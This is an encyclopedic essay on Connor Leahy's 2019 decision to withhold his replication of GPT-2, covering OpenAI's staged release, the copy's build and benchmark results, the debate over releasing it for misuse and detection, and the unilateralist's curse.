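# Connor Leahy's "The Hacker Learns to Trust": withholding a GPT-2 replication

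## GPT-2, its staged release and Leahy's attempt to copy it

In his June 2019 essay "The Hacker Learns to Trust", Connor Leahy explained why he would not release a language model he had trained. Leahy, then a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had built the model as a copy of GPT-2, which the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI had announced four months earlier and was holding back for fear of misuse. A week before the essay, he had announced that he would put his copy online on 1 July. His change of mind is part of a wider debate about publication norms, the expectations researchers share about what to publish, when, and after what checks.

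### Language models and their weights

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

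*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, reported record results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, none of which had been used to train the model. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could produce a page or more of coherent text in a matching style. But OpenAI got reasonable samples only about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and some samples described fires burning under water.

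A model's parameters are the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion. The weights are the trained values of those parameters, stored in a file of a few gigabytes. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own machines as often as they like, and nobody else can monitor its use or switch it off. Once strangers have downloaded the file, nobody can recall it.

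They can also modify the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts they choose. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's later report on the affair, describes a test that helps explain why this worried people. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies assembled four collections of extremist writing and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each. The resulting models picked up each ideology fairly quickly and produced text consistent with it. Fine-tuning also made machine-written text harder to detect. A simple detector based on the original model was right 83 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 76 per cent on text from a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

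### What OpenAI held back, and for how long

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the technical paper, some code for generating text, and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger models' weights. The next day, Howard (2019) pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that this was unusual in a field that normally shared its trained models. He also found that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with annoyance.

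OpenAI listed four misuses it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. People could already do all of these things by hand, but a good text generator would let them do more at lower cost. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and hoped that other researchers would use the case to work out norms for later and more dangerous systems.

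OpenAI also expected copies, and acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers had the means to reproduce the model and publish it. Withholding the weights would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give everyone else time to talk. The plan therefore allowed for a replication, meaning an independent attempt to train a model equivalent to one that someone else has described, although OpenAI seems to have had organisations in mind rather than undergraduates.

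In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing the smaller versions of a model first and the larger ones later, with time in between to study misuse. The full release took nine months.

| Release, 2019 | Parameters | Count as first reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
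| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

(OpenAI had miscounted at first, so writing from the period, Leahy's included, refers to the two smallest models as 117M and 345M.)

Other groups' progress influenced OpenAI's release schedule. When it released the second model, OpenAI argued that many groups could already train something as good, and it counted the likelihood of replication among the factors in its decisions. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release at full size. On 5 November OpenAI released the largest model with open weights, meaning that anyone could download them. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the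 largest. The small gain between the last two made release look less risky, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months of monitoring.

Leahy's posts fall between the second and third stages, when the public had the 355-million model and nothing larger from OpenAI.

### How Leahy built his copy

The author page of Leahy on the blogging site Medium dates two posts to 6 June 2019. One was a long essay, "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker", which argued for releasing the copy and asked readers to talk him out of it. The other was a technical account. "The Hacker Learns to Trust" followed on 13 June, together with a short addendum on the quality of the model. (A forum summary from the time puts the gap at six days.)

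Leahy's technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes an unlikely project. He had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He had never worked with the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, and remembered almost nothing of TensorFlow, the Google software he would use. He spent around 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, working in a university computer lab with an old laptop.

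The heavy computing happened at Google, so the laptop did not matter. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud programme lent researchers TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, for free. Leahy told the programme's staff whenever he ran out of capacity, and to his surprise they usually gave him more without asking for formal qualifications. He ended up with a "pod" of linked TPUs that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's own machine, and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on it for about a week, with interruptions.

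Leahy spent between 600 and 800 euros of his own money on creating the dataset, testing code and running experiments. This didn't include the computing that Google gave him for free. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes another copy made at Brown University that summer, also with free computing from Google, which it values at about 50,000 dollars. In a January 2026 note reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of OpenAI's original training run at roughly 43,000 dollars; by then he could train a slightly better model for about 73 dollars. In 2019, a student could attempt this only with donated computing worth many times what he spent himself, but such donations were available on request.

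Radford and colleagues had published the model's architecture, including the 48 layers of the largest version. They had said much less about how they trained it, so Leahy had to improvise there.

Leahy first had to collect the text. OpenAI had gathered pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points of net approval from other users. Leahy scraped his own collection in the same way, included newer links, and extracted the text from the web pages with one of the two programs OpenAI had used. He could not tell from the paper how OpenAI had fed documents into the model, so he guessed that it had joined them with a marker between them. He also made his own change to the training procedure, so that 70 per cent of the time it drew only on longer texts.

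Leahy next had to choose an optimizer, the procedure that sets how far each parameter moves after each batch of text. He believed OpenAI had used Adam, a common one. Adam keeps two extra running figures for every parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs another 3 billion numbers. Leahy could not fit all of this into the memory of his TPUs, even at reduced precision, and did not know how OpenAI had managed it. He switched to Adafactor, which saves memory by storing compressed summaries of those figures instead.

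Leahy also had to guess two more settings. The learning rate schedule controls how the size of the adjustments changes during training, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Together, these departures meant that Leahy's model had the right size and shape but might not have learned as much as GPT-2.

By 6 June he had already published two smaller models. One was a weaker version of OpenAI's smallest model. The other, which he called PrettyBig, was slightly larger than the 345M model, which he noted technically made it the largest GPT-2 then available to the public. He planned to release the full-size copy in July.

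### How good the copy was

Language models are usually judged by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. It is calculated from the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next in a passage. The average of the negative base-2 logarithms of those probabilities is a number of bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to that number. A perplexity of 8 (3 bits) means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely words.

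With OpenAI's help, Leahy obtained perplexities for his model on three standard test sets. WikiText2 consists of Wikipedia articles, and PTB (the Penn Treebank) consists of newspaper text. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, using passages chosen so that a human reader needs at least 50 tokens of context to get that word. In the table, the first two columns of scores come from Leahy's *Addendum* and the last from Radford and colleagues.

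| Test set | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Leahy's copy, 1.5 billion | GPT-2, 124 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 29.41 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 35.13 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 | 65.85 |

The gap was widest on LAMBADA, where GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and the copy 109.47, or about 3.1 and 6.8 bits per predicted word (LAMBADA scores only final words). GPT-2 typically gave the right word a probability of about 12 per cent, and the copy gave it a little under 1 per cent. The gap was 1.2 bits on WikiText2 and 2.5 on PTB. LAMBADA tests the use of text further back, so the copy may have been particularly poor at that, but these three results are not enough to establish it.

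As the last column shows, the copy did worse on all three sets than the smallest GPT-2, which had about a twelfth as many parameters and which anyone had been able to download since February. Perplexity is only an indirect guide to how convincing a model's writing is, but Leahy also thought the copy wrote less well than the smallest GPT-2. He did not think that his model, as it stood, was even as dangerous as that 117M version.

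In the addendum, Leahy admitted the mistakes behind his announcement of a replication. He had let his training and evaluation texts mix, which tends to inflate a model's scores because the test then contains passages from its training. He had used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand, and the samples he had shown came from a version about halfway through training. Above all, he had not taken the time to measure the model properly. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and code as close to the paper as he could make it, so he assumed that the result would match. He attributed his haste to cold feet once he realised what he thought he had built.

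He also believed that he had since found the quirks that held the model back, and that they were "easy to fix". But according to a later README for *GPT2*, his code repository, he never reached the original's full performance with this code, and he found no bug that would explain why. The missing details in OpenAI's paper cannot fully explain the shortfall either. Gokaslan and colleagues faced much the same gaps and could not get answers from OpenAI's researchers, yet they reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They had started from the code and settings of Grover, a comparable model from another group, so much of the tuning was already done, while Leahy had started closer to scratch.

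Even a weak copy might have helped someone with better settings train a stronger model. Leahy suggested that they could start training from his weights instead of from random numbers, a practice known as a warm start, and save a good part of the computing. He had not tested this and gave no figure for the saving.

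## The case for releasing the copy, and how it held up

When Leahy published "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker", an essay of about 11,000 words, he still believed that his copy was as good as GPT-2. He opened by saying he was "100% open" to being wrong, and asked for arguments that might show it. Unless somebody persuaded him otherwise, by email or on Twitter, he would put the full model online on 1 July. He spent most of the essay defending this plan.

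Some of Leahy's motives had little to do with safety. He had seen OpenAI's decision as corporate greed, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, which is based partly on interviews with the people involved. To Leahy, OpenAI was "a big entity that's hoarding information", and he found copying GPT-2 more attractive because of the mystique around it. *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own*, Wen Geng's report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a similar mixture of anger ("Information should be free") and a feeling that replicating the model would be cool.

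Leahy's safety argument for release was that people already had trouble knowing what to believe online, and a public text generator could push them to face the problem. According to Wen Geng's summary, Leahy preferred raising awareness and looking for solutions to being afraid of machine-written fake news. He also did not want to leave the problem to detection software, since a reader who relies on a detector still has to trust the detector.

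This argument needs a model convincing enough to worry people, but not so convincing that it does serious damage before they adjust. Leahy's copy turned out too weak to worry anyone, but he did not know that yet. He told Shevlane that he thought most people who responded had agreed with releasing it. The objectors included a Spanish website about pregnancy and motherhood.

Others had been arguing about OpenAI's decision since February. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) and then a reply, Eric Zelikman's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). The general case for release, as Leahy and others made it, rests on four premises:

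1. Other people can build the same model anyway.
2. The model adds little harm to what people can already do.
3. Releasing it helps the public and the builders of defences to adapt.
4. Withholding it shuts out researchers who cannot afford to train their own.

### Whether others would have built it anyway

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Howard estimated that training a copy in a month on rented hardware would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy the machine for about $20,000. Leahy told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need", and that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did. He thought the main obstacle was getting the computing power.

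OpenGPT-2 is the best test of this premise because the replication succeeded. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 22 August 2019. Gokaslan and colleagues gave two main reasons. OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and they wanted to show that it was not. They also thought large language models were the best available tool against machine-written text, so defenders needed one. Shevlane notes that OpenGPT-2's perplexities were generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 but better than those of the second largest. This made it the first model of roughly full GPT-2 strength that anyone could easily download.

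The title of the students' post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", needs some qualification. Their estimate of 50,000 dollars covers one training run. The whole project used about 500,000 dollars' worth of free computing, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted because they trained ten models and the first was the best. The post originally gave the larger figure, but the students removed it as misleading after a reader asked whether "you can too" meant people with a spare half-million dollars. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train one model for under 10,000 dollars in a little over a month.

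Google had commercial reasons to pay for the computing in both student projects. Gokaslan said the company wanted people to see large models running on its own chips rather than Nvidia's. After the publicity around Leahy, Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. So in 2019 students could replicate the model if they found a sponsor, which was harder than the title suggests, though still easier than OpenAI would have liked.

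How much this supports release depends on how useful a delay is. If Leahy's copy had worked, releasing it on 1 July would have put a full-strength model online about seven weeks before OpenGPT-2 and eighteen weeks before OpenAI's release. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept such a model from malicious downloaders for about four to seven months. Howard thought such a delay was useful because a sudden release would have left people no time to prepare. Zelikman expected a public copy within a few months but still supported OpenAI, partly because the delay gave lawmakers some chance to respond.

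Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) raise a more basic objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on whether publishing AI research prevents or assists misuse. They accept that publication does less harm if attackers could have made the discovery themselves. But they don't think a researcher should take into account the likelihood that another researcher will publish. They say the researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", because otherwise everyone can justify publishing by saying that others will, and everything gets published.

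Someone interested only in the effects of a single release could reject this rule, because holding back gains only a month if another group is certain to publish next month. But in the summer of 2019 no such release was certain. None of the groups that had told OpenAI about their replications by August had released a full-size model, so being able to build one did not mean a group would publish it.

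Replication by experts is also weak evidence about who benefits from a download. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of research but could not have produced it. Published weights matter most to people who can run a model but can't pay to train one. A government did not need Leahy's file, but it might have been useful to a small-time spammer, who was unlikely to get Google to sponsor the training.

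### How much harm the model could add

Zhang doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous, and thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. In OpenAI's featured sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals are named after their single distinctive horn but later have four horns.

Zelikman replied that much online manipulation doesn't require long, coherent articles. The main danger discussed in the essay was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake public comments in favour of ending US net neutrality rules had been easy to spot because they all followed nearly the same format. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive, but a language model could produce any number of short, varied comments in support of any position, and the model's inconsistencies hardly matter in text that short.

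Research at Cornell University, one of the partners OpenAI gave access to GPT-2, lends some support to both. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraph or two, generated 20 versions with each model, and picked the three or four most readable. According to Solaiman and colleagues, people found the passages from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time. The figure was around 75 per cent for the two larger models, statistically similar to that for the real articles. In a follow-up, a script selected the passages instead of people. Many participants explained away errors in the text, and some who noticed inaccuracies or missing sources still called the story plausible.

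That weakens Zhang's argument, because readers were more forgiving of incoherence than Zhang assumed. But the premise concerns added harm, and the figures on that favour release. When Leahy wrote his essay, anyone could already download the 355-million model. A full-strength copy would have raised the credibility of hand-picked passages by about nine percentage points, and the 774-million model, which OpenAI published in August, did about as well. These results come from a few passages, and they measure whether people found a story credible, not whether it changed their opinions or behaviour.

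OpenAI also looked for misuse directly, by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2. OpenAI believed the press coverage in February had prompted most of this talk, which had declined by mid-May. A few people announced explicit plans, but those discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. By November some were discussing spam and phishing, but OpenAI had still found nobody writing code or documentation for either.

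The monitoring was unlikely to detect the groups that Solaiman and colleagues considered most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. These were highly skilled and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones, which do not plan on public forums. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Sophisticated criminals would have been similarly hard to detect.

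This weakens the evidence less than one might expect, because states could train their own models and a public download would have changed little for them. Free weights help amateurs and moderately skilled programmers most, and OpenAI could observe those people much better. A bigger problem is that the public had only the smaller models for most of the nine months, so OpenAI was largely watching what people did with weaker models than the one it was deciding whether to release. The findings are also all about 2019. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and its quiet first year is no guide to how people use today's models in influence operations.

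### Whether exposure helps people adapt

The argument closest to Leahy's own appears most fully in Zhang's essay, which divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked images. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so societies have to restrict access to them. Deception, however, loses much of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, while Photoshop has done fairly little damage because everybody has heard of it. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

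Zelikman thought the comparison failed because people mostly inform each other in words, and use pictures to back the words up. Becoming wary of photographs is cheap. Becoming wary of all text from strangers is not, and the essay goes through what it might involve:

- Sites could verify that every user is a person, at the cost of some anonymity, and people could still sell their verified accounts.
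- Users could listen only to people they already trust, which would formalise echo chambers and make open forums unworkable.
- Everyone could write longer and more complex posts, until the models caught up.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue more generally that many supporters of disclosure borrowed their argument from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws. Publishing works there because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw and spreads automatically. But the "flaw" that a text generator exploits is people's habit of believing what others write, which is usually useful. Telling people to be suspicious may also make them distrust things that are true.

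OpenAI had already warned the public by publishing samples and explaining its fears, and Howard found that every layperson he spoke to was stunned. He still thought the weights would add something, because a tool remains abstract and mysterious to people who can't try it, and because defenders need the same tools as attackers. Cohen put this more strongly in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), arguing that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

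OpenAI's work on detection is a partial test of Cohen's claim. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector that recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy. They built it on RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that is not designed to write text, and found that it worked better than a detector of the same size built on GPT-2. By contrast, the developers of Grover, the news-writing model whose code the Brown students adapted, had concluded that a generator was the best detector of its own output. Training a detector on RoBERTa requires samples of the generator's text but not its weights, and in May OpenAI had published samples from all four versions of GPT-2. The samples from the largest model were necessary, because detectors trained on smaller models' text did worse on text from larger ones. Outside researchers could therefore do much of this work without a release.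 But they could not fine-tune the withheld model or change how it selected words, as an attacker might, and then test their detectors on the result.

Even 95 per cent accuracy is less useful than it sounds. Suppose one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine-written posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flags will be mistakes. OpenAI thought a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. The 95 per cent figure also came from long passages. Accuracy passed 90 per cent only at about 70 words, and many of the comments Zelikman worried about would be shorter.

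Attackers can adapt too. When the Grover team kept only those of their model's articles that got past a detector, these were harder to catch until the team retrained the detector on many of them. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to keep relying heavily on other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address or how quickly a user writes. Platforms already used such signals against human-written spam, and did not need GPT-2's weights to do so.

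### Who loses when a model stays private

The remaining premise concerns fairness and scientific progress more than security. Howard pointed out that small organisations without roughly $100,000 to spend could not use the technology at full scale, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay. Zhang added that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's models, and that published models let outsiders check extraordinary claims.

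This is hard to reconcile with the claim that anyone could replicate GPT-2. Any price that kept out poor researchers also kept out poor spammers, and a determined researcher could get around it if a determined student could. Supporters of release can hold both views only if they think the price deterred honest users more than dishonest ones. That may be true, but neither Howard nor Zhang offers evidence for it.

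The Brown project shows that openness has real benefits. To train their model, Gokaslan and Cohen built OpenWebText, an imitation of OpenAI's unpublished dataset, and they put it online too. It was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in February, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). It also contributed to the development of RoBERTa, the model behind OpenAI's best detector, so OpenAI benefited from the work of students who had defied its release policy. But these benefits came from the data, which the students could have published without releasing the weights of OpenGPT-2.

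Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave scientific benefits out of their calculation, and accept that these may outweigh a loss of security. Zelikman proposed sharing the model with some non-profit institutions under contract. OpenAI did something similar with four research partners, using legal agreements or a secure interface, but the negotiations were long and each new partner added some risk of a leak. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, shared his largest model far more freely. He told Shevlane that researchers only had to email him, that a university address helped, and that he would search for their names online before sending the weights.

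## The case for withholding it: precedent, trust and acting alone

Leahy decided not to publish his model without giving up most of his reasons for wanting to. In "The Hacker Learns to Trust" he said that the replies to his first essay had weakened some of his beliefs, but that "overall I still stand by most of what I said". What changed his mind was an argument about how researchers should treat each other's safety concerns. (The account of the essay given here rests on passages that other people quoted from it.)

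### Two conversations

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately, and he talked for about an hour with Jack Clark, its policy director, and with Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two of the researchers behind GPT-2. They did not accuse him of anything. He was reassured to learn that OpenAI had debated its decision more than the announcement suggested. Clark also told him about the model's possible dangers and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. The conversation gave Leahy a lot to think about, but he "still wasn't really convinced to not release".

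Leahy then reached his new view through a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to a later account by Michaël Trazzi, people from MIRI convinced Leahy that releasing the model would set a "bad precedent".

### The argument from precedent

Leahy's new argument runs roughly as follows:

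1. Someone will eventually build an AI system that is truly dangerous.
2. Researchers need widely accepted safety norms before that happens.
3. Norms grow out of the way people handle actual cases, including this one.
4. Careers and market share already depend on publishing first. If researchers also ridicule or override anyone who delays a release for safety, the result will be a race to the bottom on precautions.
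5. Researchers should therefore respect a colleague's safety concern and allow time for evaluation, even if the concern later proves wrong.

Releasing the GPT-2 replication would have broken the rule in the last step. The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research, highlighted Leahy's worry about celebrating "a lone individual" who overrides other researchers' reasonable concerns.

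Leahy's main argument doesn't require GPT-2 to have been dangerous, or OpenAI to have been right to withhold it. In the *Addendum*, he wrote that it didn't depend on the strength of his own copy either. His second, smaller reason did depend on the copy, because somebody might use its weights as a starting point for training a better model. He expected releasing his copy to have some effect, though much less than releasing the real GPT-2.

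Staff at OpenAI had reasoned similarly. A senior employee later told an interviewer that the field had to start changing its publication norms while the idea still seemed like "a big joke", or it would not be ready five years later, when the norms would matter. Some outsiders accepted this argument without sharing OpenAI's fears about the model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good in this case because GPT-2 was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Decoder's 2026 article *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes her remark. Shah did not know whether GPT-2 was dangerous, but thought the decision's most important effect was to start a discussion of safety norms where none had existed. Sebastian Ruder, who writes a newsletter on language processing, thought the debate was important whether or not OpenAI should release the model,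 and credited Leahy with stressing this.

The third step seems the most doubtful, because a case can start a discussion without producing a norm. Shah noticed this when Grover's developers adopted a release plan much like OpenAI's. They planned to publish their two smaller models and give the largest to researchers who signed a form. Shah liked the apparent cooperation but wished they had explained their reasons, since the field would eventually need norms for such decisions and could not always follow whoever went first. Leahy's example has the same limitation. Another researcher could learn from it to hold back when a colleague is worried, but not how long to wait or what evidence should end the delay.

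False alarms are another drawback. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark looked back at the decision and compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. If warnings tend to come years early, a rule of respecting mistaken ones will mostly delay harmless systems, and researchers may stop listening to warnings. Leahy would presumably answer that establishing the habit is worth a few months' delay. That is plausible for GPT-2, but it depends on the delays staying short.

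### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy's worry about individuals acting alone resembles a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the step happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic actor decides. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have brought in wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

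Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates the value of release with some random error, and releases the model if the estimate comes out positive. If each has a probability p of making this mistake, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five actors each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of a harmful release. With ten actors, the chance of a harmful release is 65 per cent. This is true even if nobody is selfish or reckless and the individual estimates don't lean towards optimism. The average estimate of a large group tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and it rises as the group grows.

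GPT-2 fits the model. Several groups had replicated it, and any group with a full-size copy could publish it permanently without permission. They all held back for months, until two students at Brown published theirs.

By the same arithmetic, if one of the five actors resolves never to release, the risk falls only from 41 to 34 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues' remedy lifts the curse only if everyone in the situation adopts it. Leahy's decision could therefore do much good only if other people followed his example, which is why he concentrates on precedent.

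The model fits Leahy's case less well in another respect. The 41 per cent is the chance of a mistake if release is harmful. If release is beneficial, having more actors helps, because someone will probably release it even if the others are too cautious. It is hard to say which situation Leahy was in, because there was little evidence that a full-size GPT-2 would add much harm.

The errors were not independent either, because everyone judging GPT-2 had seen the same announcement and samples. If all the actors always made the same mistake, the risk would stay at 10 per cent however many of them there were, so the simple formula probably overstates the risk. Shared information also makes agreement less reassuring, since ten people who rely on one blog post can all repeat its mistakes.

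A third difference is that everyone in the model wants the common good. OpenAI had a reputation and a business to build, Google wanted to show off its chips, and Leahy had admitted that copying GPT-2 appealed to him partly because it was cool. When interests differ, the person who acts alone may have better motives than those who hold back. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay attacking the idea, gives the example of the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked. Many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed.

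### What a careful actor should do

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to counter the curse. The actors can share their information and reasoning before deciding. They can lower their own estimates to allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic. Or they can keep their opinions and let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Leahy tried the first by asking for counterarguments. He ended up close to the third, deferring to OpenAI while still believing most of what he had written against its decision.

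*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops the second approach and shows that the curse in its worst form affects only actors who ignore what other people's silence implies. An actor who considers it might reason that their decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case everyone else, being equally sensible, has probably concluded that publishing is a bad idea. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, nobody could infer anything about the others' opinions from their silence, so the solution is to publish only some of the time.

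The post gives an example with 15 actors, each of whom judges correctly 75 per cent of the time. Good and bad publications are equally likely, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly staying silent. An actor who thinks publication would be good should then go ahead only about 15 per cent of the time. If everyone simply follows their own judgement, the post's formulas give an almost 99 per cent chance that someone publishes something harmful. That chance falls to about 43 per cent if actors hold back this way, and below 2 per cent if they decide by majority vote.

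Leahy was sensible to ask for other opinions before acting, but it is less clear whose opinions he should have counted. The replies came from people who happened to read his essay, and they may have favoured release. As of August, all the groups that could have released a copy were still holding back, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether a vote should include only those able to act or everyone the action would affect. For a text generator, the second group would include almost anyone who reads things online.

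The more general objection is that people who act alone have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have helped in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis to the list of beneficial dissenters, and points out that people already face strong pressure to conform. It recommends that anyone who wants to stop an action argue from its specific harms. This challenges Leahy directly, because his main argument deliberately does not rely on any specific harm from GPT-2.

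Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have discouraged independent action so heavily that the unilateralist's curse moved them closer to the right amount of it. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so it may now have little bias against acting alone. This agrees with Leahy's complaint about the pressure to publish. Both sides are guessing how strongly people are still discouraged from acting alone, and the answer may differ between a university department and a company.

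*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a more practical way to decide when to worry about the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch problems. The curse matters most where society has no such protection: small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies. Armstrong thought that future AI would meet all three conditions but that the AI of 2016 did not. GPT-2 was new and almost unregulated, and no later test could catch a mistake once the weights were public. But nobody had made a convincing case that it could cause an extreme disaster. By this standard, Leahy was applying a rule for future systems to a model that did not yet need it, which is roughly how he described his decision.

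### Whether the gesture was empty

The LessWrong user 9eB1 pointed out that releasing the copy would not have affected the world, because the model did not work well enough. The user called withholding it "purely symbolic" and said it might even have deprived people without corporate backing of something to learn from. Leahy largely agreed. In a comment under his essay, he called the decision "mostly symbolic" and said he wanted to signal good-faith cooperation. He expected that someone would succeed one day, and he wanted cooperation to be the default by then.

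He also said that when he learned how weak the copy was, his first thought was that he might as well release it and apologise. So by his own account, the failure did not give him an excuse for withholding the model. It did mean he had little to give up by withholding it. A researcher with a model as good as GPT-2 would have had to give up much more, so Leahy's example is weak evidence about what such a person would do. The signal may not have reached many people either. Trazzi later talked to an OpenAI employee who remembered mainly that Leahy had not benchmarked his model carefully enough.

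### Argument or respect

9eB1 also doubted that the argument itself was the main reason Leahy withheld the model. 9eB1 thought that Leahy, an unknown student, had taken important people's ideas "extra seriously" because they treated him with respect. 9eB1 suspected that he would have released the model out of spite if the same argument had come as an insult on an anonymous message board. And once the copy turned out to be a failure, 9eB1 thought, a thoughtful essay about not releasing it was the option that made Leahy look best.

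Ben Pace, who had started the discussion, replied that Leahy had spent an hour with friendly people from a high-status company without changing his mind, and that someone who mainly wanted their approval would have given in. Leahy had also promised to read every reply, including those from strangers, and had answered some that were mostly sneering. Pace accepted that status probably played some part. He also admitted that he had formed his opinion before learning how weak the copy was, and that its weakness made a release less attractive to anyone seeking fame.

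The OpenAI meeting is good evidence against the simplest version of 9eB1's theory, but it does not rule out the milder claim that Leahy would have listened only if treated well. Pace called that claim true but not very important, and added that Leahy would probably have engaged with disrespectful arguments too, since he had replied to the sneering ones. Leahy's essay gives the claim some support. He had expected hostility and could not imagine that anyone at OpenAI or MIRI would want to talk to him. The first lesson he drew was that the AI world is full of "smart, good natured and open people". His motives do not affect whether the argument from precedent is sound, but they do affect how well such a norm would work. If people cooperate only after a friendly conversation, laboratories will have to find the time to talk to outsiders.

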